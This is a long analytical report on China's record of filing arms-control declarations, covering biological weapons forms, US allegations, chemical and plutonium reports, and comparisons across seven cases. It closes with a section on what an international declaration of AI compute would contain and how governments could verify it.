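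It is also unclear whether China has made any of its reports public. The ministry names the subjects they cover but doesn't reproduce the reports themselves. Even officials with access to the reports may need a translator. About 1% of the 437 reports that members filed between 2017 and 2021 were in Chinese, which roughly matches the five that China filed. In 2023 the support unit announced that its website would offer automated translation.

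The Defence Ministry is one of the agencies that coordinate China's work on the treaty. This gives the military a formal channel for passing on what it knows, so a gap in the reports is unlikely to mean that nobody thought to ask it.

### What the United States says is missing

Most of what outsiders know about the contents of China's reports comes from the State Department, whose officials can read them. In its April 2025 compliance report, the department acknowledges that China has filed every year but lists three omissions. No 2026 edition appears to be public.

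The most serious alleged omission is an offensive weapons programme. The US State Department assesses that China ran one from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and says it "reportedly" made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxins and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularaemia. According to the department, China has never disclosed any of this in its reports.

The department also says that China has never named two sites where the department believes the weapons were made, one in Beijing and one in Lingbao, a town in Henan province. This matters less, because Form F requires a country to disclose its programme, with dates and a summary of the work, but not to give addresses.

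The American dates are confused, which affects what China is accused of. According to the 2025 report, production took place before China signed the BWC in 1972. The government in Taiwan signed that year, not Beijing, which may explain the error. Beijing joined in November 1984. The Washington Times (2022) wrote in its account of an earlier edition that the last production plant, at Lingbao, stopped work in 1987, after Beijing had joined.

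If production ended by 1972, it broke no promise under the BWC, and China's only failing on production was not disclosing it later. If Lingbao operated until 1987, China made biological weapons for more than two years after promising not to. The department's formal finding says only that it lacks the information to tell whether China got rid of the programme, as the treaty requires.

The remaining omission concerns current work. American officials say that Chinese research organisations conduct and direct military research on marine toxins (poisons from sea creatures such as shellfish and pufferfish), and that China's reports leave out the work of Chinese institutions that identify and test these toxins. According to The Washington Times (2024), this complaint first appeared in the April 2024 edition.

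Whether China should have reported this research depends on its purpose. Military research on protecting troops from toxins would belong in part 2 of Form A, but a university studying cone snail venom to develop a painkiller would have no reason to report it there. The department doesn't name the institutions, so outsiders can't tell which kind of research this was. The department adds that China can probably use public AI tools for work relevant to biological weapons, but that is true of many countries, and none of the forms covers such use.

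These accusations are more specific than the American claims about Chinese chemical weapons in 1999, which gave no location. The department, which has raised questions about China's compliance with the BWC since 1993, names two places and lists the agents. But it has published no documents, photographs or witness statements to support the accusations. Anthrax spores can survive in soil for decades, so samples from Lingbao might still settle part of the question, but no foreign inspector has the right to collect them.

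The chapter on China in the 2025 report does not mention two earlier allegations. In January 2021 the State Department claimed in a fact sheet that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had done secret work for the Chinese military, including animal experiments, since at least 2017. The year before, an unnamed official had spoken of "potential biological experiments on ethnic minorities", according to The Washington Times (2021). American intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that the virus behind COVID-19 was not developed as a biological weapon.

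The newspaper also noticed that the 2021 edition dropped the word "potential" from its description of China's military research, and took this as a sign of new intelligence. The 2025 finding uses the word twice, so either the evidence became weaker or the 2021 change meant less than the newspaper thought.

### China's answer

China answers the accusations in general terms. The Foreign Ministry says China has always carried out all its treaty obligations "in an earnest manner", and points to a 2001 amendment to the criminal law, a 2021 biosecurity law and export controls on dangerous organisms. None of this deals with Beijing, Lingbao or marine toxins.

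The ministry's list of what the yearly reports cover includes outbreaks, high-security laboratories, laws, defence research, publications and vaccine plants. Those are the subjects of every form except F, which covers past programmes. The list ends in "etc.", so the ministry may have left out past programmes only to keep it short, but the omission also fits the American claim that China declares nothing under that heading.

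In its 1997 chemical declaration, by contrast, China did admit to a small offensive programme. This may be because the chemical treaty legally required the admission and sent inspectors to certify that the plants were gone, while Form F is a political commitment that nobody checks.

The dates may matter too. China had ended its chemical programme by the time the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, so it could declare the programme without admitting a breach. If American officials are right that the biological programme lasted until the late 1980s, declaring it honestly on Form F would mean admitting a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. A government in that position would probably not report the programme. A government that had never had one would also report nothing, so the reports alone can't show which is true of China.

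### The meetings that stopped

The UN unit doesn't question what states write, so another government has to. American and Chinese officials met every year from 2017 to 2019 to discuss the treaty. The Washington Times, citing the State Department's report, wrote that they arranged a video conference in 2020 because of the pandemic, but the Chinese officials cited unspecified technical problems and did not join.

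Beijing then postponed an online meeting in 2021 and cancelled another in early 2022, according to *China's Secretive Work in Biotechnology*, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. The newspaper and the think tank are both hostile to the Chinese government. The technical problems Chinese officials cited in 2020 could explain one missed call but not three. Relations were poor in those years, and Chinese officials may have expected any conversation about biology to become an argument about the origins of COVID-19.

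The talks do not seem to have recovered. The State Department's account of its efforts in 2024 mentions no bilateral meeting with China about the BWC. The only step it records is the American complaint at the OPCW about toxins and drug-based agents.

Other governments probably lose more from the lapse of these meetings than they would from a missing report. The yearly form contains only what China chose to write, while in a meeting their officials can at least ask why something was left out. The BWC doesn't require China to hold such meetings every year, so skipping them doesn't count against its filing record.

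### What a perfect filing record is worth

A government can file its reports every year while breaking the treaty. Russia, counting the Soviet Union's filings, is one of nine countries that filed in all 35 rounds from 1987 to 2021. For the first five of those years, the Soviet Union was secretly running a huge biological weapons programme, whose existence President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992.

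The State Department believes Russia still has an offensive programme. It says Russia's reports have consistently declared "nothing new" about defence research and have never mentioned any of the military's biological sites, including an institute at Sergiyev Posad that Russia has spent millions of dollars renovating. Russian law also makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme.

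The table covers the four states whose BWC compliance the department questioned in 2025. The number of reports comes from the UN unit.

| State | Reports filed, 1987 to 2021 | American complaint about the contents | American finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 35 of 35 | Nothing new on defence research; no military sites | Violation |
| China | 33 of 35 | No past programme; no marine toxins | Concern |
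| Iran | 11 of 35 | Incomplete in 2016 and 2021 | Concern |
| North Korea | 1 of 35 | Declared nothing relevant in 1990 | Violation |

One of the two states that Washington accuses of outright violations has the best filing record, and the other has the worst. Washington's findings could be wrong, but they give no reason to think that a state that files regularly is more likely to comply.

China's reports seem fuller than Russia's. The United States complains that they omit specific things, not that China fills its forms with "nothing new". Russia has been more open about past programmes, though, since it has at least acknowledged, however incompletely, that the Soviet one existed.

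The Johns Hopkins study suggests that the weakness is in the system as much as in any one country. Between May 2023 and January 2024, Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 people, 38 from national delegations to the BWC and 15 independent experts. Many worried that reports were inaccurate or incomplete. Several said states share only what they want because the reports aren't legally binding. Interviewees thought a government was unlikely to report anything incriminating, or even anything that others couldn't already find elsewhere.

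Some gaps are innocent, because governments disagree about what counts as defence research, translate key terms differently, or lack the staff to survey all their laboratories. But nobody reviews the reports or asks states about them, so a reader can't tell a mistake from a lie. OPCW inspectors, by contrast, raise problems with a chemical declaration on the spot and recommend corrections.

The forms are also out of date. They may miss the large amount of risky research that scientists do in laboratories below the top level of containment. Small teams can now do work that once needed a large plant, so the staff numbers and floor area that states still report are less useful signs of a weapons programme. Anyone can now find outbreak reports and scientific papers online, often long before a yearly form arrives.

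Several of the delegates interviewed said that collecting the information helped their governments find out what their own ministries and laboratories were doing. This benefits the state that writes the report, but not the states that read it.

The study gathered opinions and did not check any state's report against the facts. The named participants include American, British and Pakistani officials but no Chinese or Russian ones, and 11 states declined to take part. The complaint that some states deliberately leave things out therefore comes largely from the governments that make the accusations. However, Guthrie reaches a similar conclusion, writing that it is "broadly agreed" that the reports are not detailed enough to assess compliance.

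### China's support for verification

China says it wants much stronger measures than the forms. In 1994 the BWC's members set up a group that went on to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement with binding declarations and visits to check them. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American defence work and company secrets. The Chinese Foreign Ministry says China took an active part in the negotiations and regretted their failure.

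China has since repeatedly called for such a system. At the 2022 review conference it proposed a verification mechanism, and the conference set up a Working Group to examine measures to strengthen the treaty, including legally binding ones. China then argued in a paper to the group that verification is the most effective way to ensure compliance and build trust. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs again encouraged the group to agree on concrete measures, "including possible legally binding ones".

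This position is odd for a government that resisted intrusive inspections in the chemical and test-ban negotiations. China may see the BWC differently. It has accepted chemical weapons inspections for almost 30 years, and a system with agreed rules would give it a better defence against American accusations than a general denial.

China also risked little by holding this position while the United States blocked the protocol, because it could blame Washington for the lack of inspectors without having to let any in. Its calls for a mechanism don't show what it would accept in practice, especially whether it would let inspectors enter a military medical institute because another member suspected it. That would mean accepting much more than China has in most other treaties.

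China also wants something in return, and in 2016 it and Pakistan proposed a regime that would combine export controls with international cooperation in biology. Many developing countries complain that Western export controls keep them from buying equipment and materials for peaceful research, so China's position on verification wins it support among them.

The members have struggled to agree. At their annual meeting in December 2025 they could not adopt a programme of work or even rules of procedure, and the meeting closed on the first of its three scheduled days, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). They agreed to hold three more sessions of the Working Group in 2026, the last from 7 to 11 December. Any recommendations will go to the next review conference, due in 2027.

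## Where China reports in full and where it does not: the seven cases compared

China has filed its biological weapons forms every year since 1989, although no law requires them and nobody checks them. Its plutonium reports were also voluntary and unchecked, but it stopped filing them after 2017. A good explanation of China's reporting has to account for both of these cases and the other five.

### The scores

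The table applies the four questions to each case. The last four columns record conditions that might explain the result.

| Case | Filed? | On time? | Complete? | Inspectors got in? | Legally binding? | Could outsiders inspect? | Civil or military? | Did other states report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Civil | Yes, about a quarter of them late |
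| Past chemical weapons programme | Yes | No sign of delay | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Military, closed | Yes, 13 others |
| Japanese chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, as crews find them | Unknown, many still buried | Yes | Yes | Yes | Military, but Japan's | Yes, Japan |
| IAEA safeguards | Yes | Not public | Unknown, China chooses the list | Yes, at the few sites selected | Yes | Only at sites on China's list | Civil | Yes, the other four nuclear-weapon states |
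| Civil plutonium | Only until 2017 | No due date, then nothing | No | No right of entry | No | No | Civil, with a possible military use | Yes, the other eight |
| NPT reports | Yes | No yearly date | No warhead numbers, but none required | No right of entry | No | No | Mostly military | Yes, the other four |
| Biological weapons reports | Yes | Unknown | Disputed | No right of entry | No | No | Both | About 60% in 2024 |

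The only outright lapse is in the plutonium reports. Most completeness entries are "unknown" because foreigners can't search for what China left out.

Meier and Staack (2022), in *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control*, also call China a party "in good standing" to the Chemical Weapons Convention and write that the OPCW inspects there without major problems. Both work at German institutes and have no obvious reason to flatter Beijing, and the same article criticises China for protecting Syria at the OPCW.

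### Legal duty and inspectors

China filed in all four cases where a treaty bound it. It also filed in two of the three where nothing did, so legal duty can't be the only reason it files.

The three voluntary reports differ in how much a government has to disclose. In an NPT report, it chooses which facts to include, and on the biological forms it decides which research counts as defence. China can complete both without revealing anything it wants to keep secret. On the plutonium form, a government gives the weight of its plutonium, which foreigners can compare with the capacity of China's reprocessing plants. This makes it much harder for China to file the form without disclosing anything.

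The four binding instruments are also the four that admit inspectors, so the table can't show whether law or inspection matters more. The two are separate in one minor duty, the yearly report on protection against chemical attack, which is binding but which inspectors don't verify. China's own account of these reports starts in 2002 and leaves out the treaty's first five years. If China skipped the reports in those years, it was less careful about a binding duty when no inspectors were coming. The evidence for that is thin, since the ministry may just have chosen 2002 as a starting point.

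A binding duty may also require very little. China, Russia and the United States all limit the IAEA to a few civil facilities. Meier and Staack, in *China's Role in Multilateral Arms Control* (2022), call such controls "symbolic at best". The safeguards row therefore looks better than it should.

### Civil and military subjects

China declared its old weapons plants and lets Japanese crews and foreign inspectors into sites that its army guards, but it has stopped publishing figures for its civil plutonium. It is therefore not consistently open about civil matters and closed about military ones.

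The civil-military distinction fits some of the table, since China reports fully on factories and gives no warhead numbers. The distinction fails for materials that can move from civil to military use. Plutonium is civil only until the government decides to use it in a weapon, and phosgene made for plastics is still a poison gas. But China says it has given up chemical weapons, while it is enlarging its nuclear force, so a reader learns much less about its military plans from its phosgene figures than they would from its plutonium figures.

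### Reciprocity, status and habit

China wants to be treated as the equal of the United States, and Meier and Staack write that it won't accept limits on its weapons unless Washington accepts similar limits. This largely explains which agreements China joins. China stayed out of the nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow because both had far larger arsenals.

Reciprocity explains much less about filing. In 2025 China sent the OPCW its industry figures on 21 March, a week before the United States, France, Germany, India and Japan sent theirs, so it wasn't waiting for them to file first. When China stopped reporting plutonium, other countries continued. Japan declared 47.3 tonnes for the end of 2017, including 10.6 tonnes held in Japan, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2017 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to IAEA* (2018). The American report for that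 year was very late, which is almost the only evidence for reciprocity in the plutonium case.

Reciprocity seems to matter more when governments are writing a treaty. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they verify compliance. The criteria include how much access inspectors get and whether inspections start automatically or need agreement. START I, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 58.69, and its successor New START scored 56.84. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82.

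Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than agreements on low-risk ones, but with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think political symmetry better explains the highest scores, since Washington and Moscow each wanted to check the other and could insist on it. The scores come from a two-day research event and depend on weights the team chose, so the decimals mean little. The explanation still fits China, which has never negotiated nuclear limits with a country of similar strength and so has never had to accept inspections in return for the right to inspect.

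Status is a separate motive. A government that wants to look responsible has a reason to file biological forms when many others don't, and Beijing does advertise its record. The November 2025 white paper, in the text printed by China Daily, says China "submits timely national reports or declarations of confidence-building measures". Concern for its standing also seems to have influenced China at the 2022 NPT review conference. Meier and Staack report that the conference president, Gustavo Zlauvinen, said China dropped its objection to wording on transparency and reporting on the second-to-last day so that a final document could go ahead, though Russia then blocked it. But years of public criticism from Japan and others have not led China to resume its plutonium reports, so concern for reputation seems not to be enough when China has strong reasons not to file.

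Another possible explanation is diplomatic habit. According to *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), China has traditionally valued declarations of intent and self-control, while the United States has put numerical limits and detailed verification first. This fits China's NPT reports, which explain its no-first-use promise at length and give no warhead total. It doesn't fit the chemical declarations, which are full of numbers, or the plutonium reports China used to file, which gave figures to a tenth of a kilogram.

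### The cost to industry

China does not report most fully where reporting takes the least work. The chemical declarations involve well over a thousand facilities, officials in every province and a catalogue of about 9,000 chemicals. The plutonium report was a short form about a material that one state-owned company handles.

Companies care about secrecy as well as paperwork, and the chemical treaty gives them more of it. The OPCW keeps most declarations confidential, while the IAEA publishes the plutonium figures. Perhaps China reports what it can keep from the public, but confidentiality hides little from the governments that Beijing worries about most, since the United States can see both the list of Chinese plants and China's biological forms.

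Cost does show up in China's proposals to the OPCW for fewer visits, but China has kept filing while making them.

### Military usefulness when the report fell due

The plutonium reports allow a better test than a comparison between treaties, because China stopped filing a report it used to file. The guidelines stayed the same, there were still no inspectors, and the other governments kept reporting, but the amount of plutonium China could separate had changed.

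The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, says China's small known plutonium stock is a bottleneck for making warheads and would eventually limit the size of its arsenal. If China published its civil plutonium stock each year, foreigners could work out how far it could raise that limit. China therefore had a military reason to stop publishing the figure even if it never meant to put civil plutonium into a weapon.

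Pavel Podvig, a nuclear analyst at the UN's disarmament research institute, told The Japan Times (2023) that China's fast reactor programme could well be "purely civilian" but that the end of the reports made him nervous.

Chinese officials have come close to giving this explanation for the missing warhead numbers. Fu Cong, then head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, listed American missile defences and possible missile deployments in Asia as threats to China's ability to strike back. In these circumstances, he said, "you can't expect China to be both transparent in doctrine and transparent in numbers". Some American analysts are sympathetic. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* argues that an end to China's secrecy might even be a bad sign, because it could mean that China was giving up its defensive posture. That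 is a fair point about warheads. It also gives China a reason to hide its plutonium, but understanding that reason does not make China's holdings easier to check.

Military usefulness as an explanation also fits the safeguards case fairly well, because the plants apparently missing from China's list are the ones best suited to making weapons plutonium. By contrast, the old chemical weapons plants and the Japanese shells had no military use to China when it declared them.

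### The account that fits best

China reports most fully on commercial activity covered by a binding treaty with inspectors, and on weapons it has given up or never owned. It reports least when it can decide for itself what to disclose and the information would reveal how far it could expand its nuclear arsenal. Both conditions hold for the plutonium figures since 2017, the warhead numbers missing from the NPT reports, and the gaps in the safeguards list.

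Military usefulness doesn't always lead to secrecy. China has offered an enrichment plant for safeguards, although enrichment can make bomb material. The plant began with Russian centrifuges, which may have made it less sensitive than the plants China built with its own centrifuges. China also declares a working military laboratory that makes small amounts of chemical warfare agent.

Military value explains the biological reports least well. The biggest omission the United States alleges is a programme that ended in the late 1980s and would be of little military use now. According to the Arms Control Association, China's official position is that it has never had an active biological weapons programme. If the American account is right, embarrassment over a past breach would be a second reason for thin reporting, and would still apply long after the subject had lost its military value.

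The seven cases also don't show how China behaves when a treaty requires it to declare something that contributes to a military force it is now building. The treaties that bind it tightly cover chemical weapons, which it says it has given up, and the nuclear instruments leave declarations up to China. So the table can't show whether China filed its chemical declarations because the law required them or because it had little to lose.

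The account would lose its best evidence if China resumed its plutonium reports while its new reprocessing plants were running. It would gain support if China found a military use for part of its chemical industry and then began leaving that part out of its declarations.

### China's wider treaty record

One agreement outside the seven cases comes close to filling the gap, because it was binding, covered current forces and allowed foreign inspections. In 1997 China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed to limit their conventional forces in border areas. China took part in the inspections and got over its early doubts about them, according to Meier and Staack. Troops on a quiet border are much less sensitive than warheads, and China's neighbours accepted the same checks. Still, the agreement is the best evidence that reciprocity can get inspectors access to Chinese military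 units.

In other negotiations, China has been readier to support verification when agreement was unlikely. Meier and Staack call its position on the Biological Weapons Convention opportunistic. They write that China tried to slow the talks on a protocol while an agreement looked possible, and joined the calls for one only after the United States had turned against it. China has also proposed a treaty with Russia to keep weapons out of space, while arguing that technology and cost make such a treaty impossible to verify.

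Some of China's lapses are merely administrative. In August 2021 it had the second-largest unpaid bill at the UN's disarmament office, at only about $300,000. It also owed the organisation preparing the nuclear test ban roughly $7 million for that year, after paying in full up to 2020. There is nothing secret about a late payment, so these debts are a reason not to assume a military motive for every gap in China's record.

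The Chinese government has stopped directly spreading nuclear weapons technology and complete missile systems, according to a Congressional Research Service report described by The Washington Times (2026). The US government says Chinese companies and other entities are still spreading them. If that is right, a declaration Beijing files in good faith could still be incomplete because a company hid something from Beijing.

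### Few cases, and failures nobody can see

Seven cases are a small sample, and they aren't independent. Three fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention, with one national authority in Beijing and one inspectorate in The Hague, and three more are nuclear. Nearly the whole table could be explained by China being open about chemicals and guarded about nuclear weapons, without mentioning law, industry or inspectors. The main evidence that this explanation is incomplete is that China reported its civil plutonium for almost 20 years.

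Governments also tend to sign treaties they expect to keep, so a good record may partly reflect which treaties they chose to sign. Gill and Medeiros recount in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that China attacked the NPT, the chemical treaty and the test-ban treaty for years before signing all three in the 1990s. Its good record under rules it eventually accepted may be a poor guide to how it would act under rules it still opposes.

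Secrecy makes China's record look cleaner under the confidential regimes than under the published ones, whatever China does. Anyone can see that a plutonium report is missing, because the IAEA publishes the ones it receives. The public would not see an undeclared chemical plant or a dispute between China and the IAEA over access. Filing is the part of the table this affects least, and China fails it in only one case.

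Research on compliance is of limited help here. The National Institute for Public Policy (2018), an American think tank, found hundreds of books and reports on arms control but far fewer on whether states comply, and fewer still on why leaders choose not to. Its own case studies include Iraq and North Korea, which other governments caught cheating, so they are an awkward comparison for China, which files most of its reports and lets most inspectors in.

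### A rival's accusations

Most accusations against China come from the United States, its main rival. Politics influences accusations on both sides. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, links the biological weapons allegations that states made in 2021 to growing tension between China, Russia and the United States. China has repeated what Meier and Staack call baseless Russian claims about Western-funded laboratories in Ukraine.

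But the pattern in the table depends very little on American claims. The IAEA's list shows that the plutonium reports stopped, and China's own NPT report leaves out warheads. The table relies on American claims only for the completeness of the biological reports and the chemical weapons declaration. If both entries were "unknown", the same account would still fit best, with one fewer exception.

American officials also don't accuse China of violating every treaty. In its annual compliance report, the State Department (2025) gave Burma, North Korea, Iran and Syria their own entries under the NPT, but not China. On the chemical treaty, it has mostly said that it can't determine whether China complies. It said so in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, and again in 2024, though relations were bad throughout.

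Frieman's *China, Arms Control, and Non-Proliferation*, which covers 1985 to 2001, finds that China didn't always meet American expectations but performed acceptably by international standards. The plutonium lapse is harder to excuse on those grounds, because China had agreed to the guidelines and eight other governments were following them.

### The gaps of other nuclear-weapon states

China can point to gaps in the records of its critics. In 2020, VOA reported, Fu Cong published a list of American failings that included leaving several arms control agreements, blocking the biological protocol, and being the only country with chemical weapons that had not finished destroying them. The last item is out of date, since the United States finished in July 2023. The others mostly concern treaties that Washington left or refused to join, which is a different fault from failing to report under a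 treaty it accepted.

Several of China's reporting gaps are ordinary for a nuclear-weapon state. Russia also opens little to the IAEA and gives no warhead total, and the United States reports irregularly. China's thin entries for safeguards and warheads therefore partly reflect the usual practice of nuclear-weapon states, though China is among the more secretive of them.

Only China has completely stopped its plutonium reports. Russia also has military secrets to protect, but it still reports. The most likely reason for the difference is that Russia has far more weapons plutonium than it needs, so its civil stock reveals little about how many warheads it could build. China's military stock is small, and its civil stock could soon exceed it.

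## What a declaration of AI compute would have to contain

AI compute has no agreed declaration form, unlike chemical plants and plutonium stores, whose forms governments spent years negotiating. The content of a compute declaration therefore has to come from researchers' proposals.

The most ambitious proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), also from the institute, examines how governments could check compliance with several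 possible rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, does the same for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into confirming that a state's declared computing is what it claims and confirming that it has no undeclared computing. Under the older treaties these tasks are called verifying correctness and completeness, and completeness is again the harder one to verify.

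### Five entries

The table gives the main entries a declaration would need.

| Entry | What it tells other states | Plainest check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The most computing the state could do | Count them and compare with production and sales records | Smuggled chips, and home-made chips whose records the state controls |
| Sites | Where inspectors should go | Visits, cameras, satellite images, location checks on the chips | Small sites look like other buildings |
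| Owners and users | Who is responsible for the chips | Rental contracts and customer lists | Companies can rent chips abroad |
| Power supply | Roughly how many chips a site could run | Electricity meters and grid records | Ordinary computing uses power too |
| Training runs and services | What the chips are for | Logs, and re-running a sample of the work | Much of the technology is unfinished |

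A chip count would be nearly useless without the chip types, because ten thousand old chips may do less computation than a thousand new ones. The declaration also needs a common unit. Researchers usually convert to "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used chip that Nvidia launched in 2022.

The threshold for declaring matters as much as the unit. Under the draft treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Such chips usually come eight to a server, so two full servers would reach the limit. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025.

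The draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². If a chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the ban. Someone with a couple of servers could therefore do little harm by the treaty's own standard. That standard is strict, though, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the banned amount.

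A threshold of thousands of chips, the scope Baker and colleagues use, would leave out most universities and small firms. Inspectors would have far fewer sites to visit, but a state could split a large project among many sites just below the threshold.

### Counting chips and keeping track of them

The simplest check is to send people to a data centre to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately, since this requires permission to enter but no new technology. Inspectors would also install cameras to check that the chips weren't moved, much as the IAEA uses cameras to monitor nuclear material.

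Inspectors can count only the chips at the sites they visit. To find out whether a state has others, they would compare its declared total with the number that factories have made and sold. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies can make advanced chips. The OPCW compares import and export figures on the same principle, and a chip comparison would probably run into mismatched records too.

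The method works best for China's imported chips, because foreign companies hold the sales records. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they have ordered few as China tries to build its own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The more chips China makes at home, the less of its compute foreign sales records will cover. Inspectors would then need to see the records of Chinese chip factories, which are more sensitive than a list of data centres.

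Smuggling creates another gap, because a seller's records end with the first buyer. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP explainer, mentions scrutiny of alleged smuggling of top-end chips. A Chinese company that obtained chips in violation of American export rules would also admit the violation by declaring them.

Renting complicates the entry for owners. The US Commerce Department has added restrictions on Chinese organisations' use of advanced processors in overseas data centres, which suggests that the US government is concerned about how much computing they rent. A declaration covering only chips in China would miss this rented computing, while one based on ownership would miss foreign companies' chips in China. Each state would have to report both the chips on its territory and those its companies use elsewhere.

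Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its answers to a server. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A cheat could only delay the answer, which would make the chip seem farther away. With several servers in different places, inspectors could confirm that a chip is still in the right part of the country without entering the building.

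The method's weak point is the key, because anyone who extracted it could put it in a small device near the declared site and move the chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart say chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on it. The method also needs new chips, or an extra processor beside each old one, so it would do little about the chips China already has.

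### What the chips are doing

A chip count sets a ceiling on what a state could do. To learn what it is actually doing, inspectors would need something like the IAEA's sum for missing nuclear material:

*unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of work that inspectors have checked*

A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run banned by the draft treaty would need about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the month's total. An operator could therefore account for 95% of the site's chip-hours and still have enough left for a banned run. Data centres often leave chips idle or lose time to faults, so a gap of that size could easily have an innocent explanation. Over several months, or at a larger site, even a very small percentage would be enough.

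The proposals offer several ways to narrow the gap.

- **Re-running samples.** An operator declares the code and data it used, and inspectors repeat part of the work to see whether they get the same result. They would need a data centre that both governments trust not to leak, and Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order".
- **Sensors outside the chips.** Power meters give an estimate of how hard a site is working. Devices on the network cables could record what chips send each other, for comparison with the declared work.
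- **Features inside the chips.** A chip could keep a secure log of what it runs. Baker and colleagues think this could leave the smallest margin of error, but inspectors would have to trust whoever made the chip.

Governments could also avoid most of the accounting by letting chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128 but only slowly with chips outside their group. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so the groups could run a chatbot but would be very inefficient at training a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing technology and without seeing anyone's code.

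AI companies would care a great deal about secrecy. An OPCW team that sees a chemical plant's pipes learns something about the business, but a stolen AI model would expose the company's main product. Most of the proposed tools therefore try to give inspectors a yes-or-no answer without showing them the model, the data or the code.

Much of the technology for checking compute declarations does not work yet. Baker and colleagues say that a determined state could probably evade the checks on and around chips until engineers make substantial progress. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one design, a tamper-proof processor attached to existing chips, would take less than two years to develop and test. Governments that wanted a declaration soon would have to accept physical visits, which are more intrusive but already possible.

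### Looking for undeclared data centres

Electricity use is the most obvious clue to a hidden site. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 with its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and large cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But a site with 5,000 would need only about 7 megawatts, no more than many factories use.

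Small sites matter more as researchers get better at training one model across several places. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could combine many sites of about 5,000 chips for one large run. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks, which seems right because an image can show a new building with cooling units but not whether it is used for AI chips, ordinary servers or cold storage.

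People may be a better source, because a large AI project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom could report a violation. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. These methods need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer in China would also take an enormous risk by reporting a state project to a foreign inspector.

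The draft treaty adds challenge inspections to these methods. It relies on intelligence agencies and domestic police to find chips at the start, before inspectors have a complete list. The first declaration would be the most important and the hardest to check, as were the declarations of chemical weapons stocks that states made when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a state left 20,000 chips off its first list, cameras at the declared sites would not record them.

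### What the proposals borrow

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft treaty provides for compulsory reports, a technical body, an executive council and challenge inspections. The biggest difference is that the draft's council would begin with only two members, the United States and China. Neither could outvote the other, so a dispute between them would probably end in deadlock.

The draft also allows each government to verify the other's compliance independently. This is closer to the arrangements between Washington and Moscow than to the OPCW's. China has long objected to inspections that begin with another state's intelligence, so the two governments would have to agree early how such intelligence could be used.

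The accounting and the cameras look more like the IAEA's methods. Baker and colleagues also borrow from nuclear non-proliferation the legal idea that if a state refuses to cooperate, others may presume it has something to hide. They suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers use exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. The NPT offers a similar exchange, with help for peaceful nuclear technology in return for safeguards.

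Some of the proposals have no close parallel in either system. Neither the OPCW nor the IAEA counts arithmetic operations, and neither limits research. The draft treaty would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, because developers could use better methods to get round a limit on computing. Inspectors can't count ideas, so the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to check this restriction.

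### Whether AI suits a treaty that counts and caps

A fixed limit on computing would loosen every year, because better training methods let developers get more capable models from the same number of operations. A missile treaty can keep the same limit for decades, since a missile built today will do roughly the same thing in ten years. Scher and colleagues accept that a model trained at their limit in future could be much more capable than one trained at it now, and they would let the coalition change the limits.

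A finished model is also easy to copy. A state that trains one dangerous model can run it on any chips it has, so a cap on training is a poor guide to how many copies are running. Baker and colleagues raise the more general problem that inspectors might prove a training run stayed under the limit without showing that the model was safe.

Another objection is that chips are general-purpose. The same data centre can train a model in the morning, then forecast weather or recommend videos in the afternoon. This objection is weaker, since the chemical plants that the OPCW inspects are general-purpose too.

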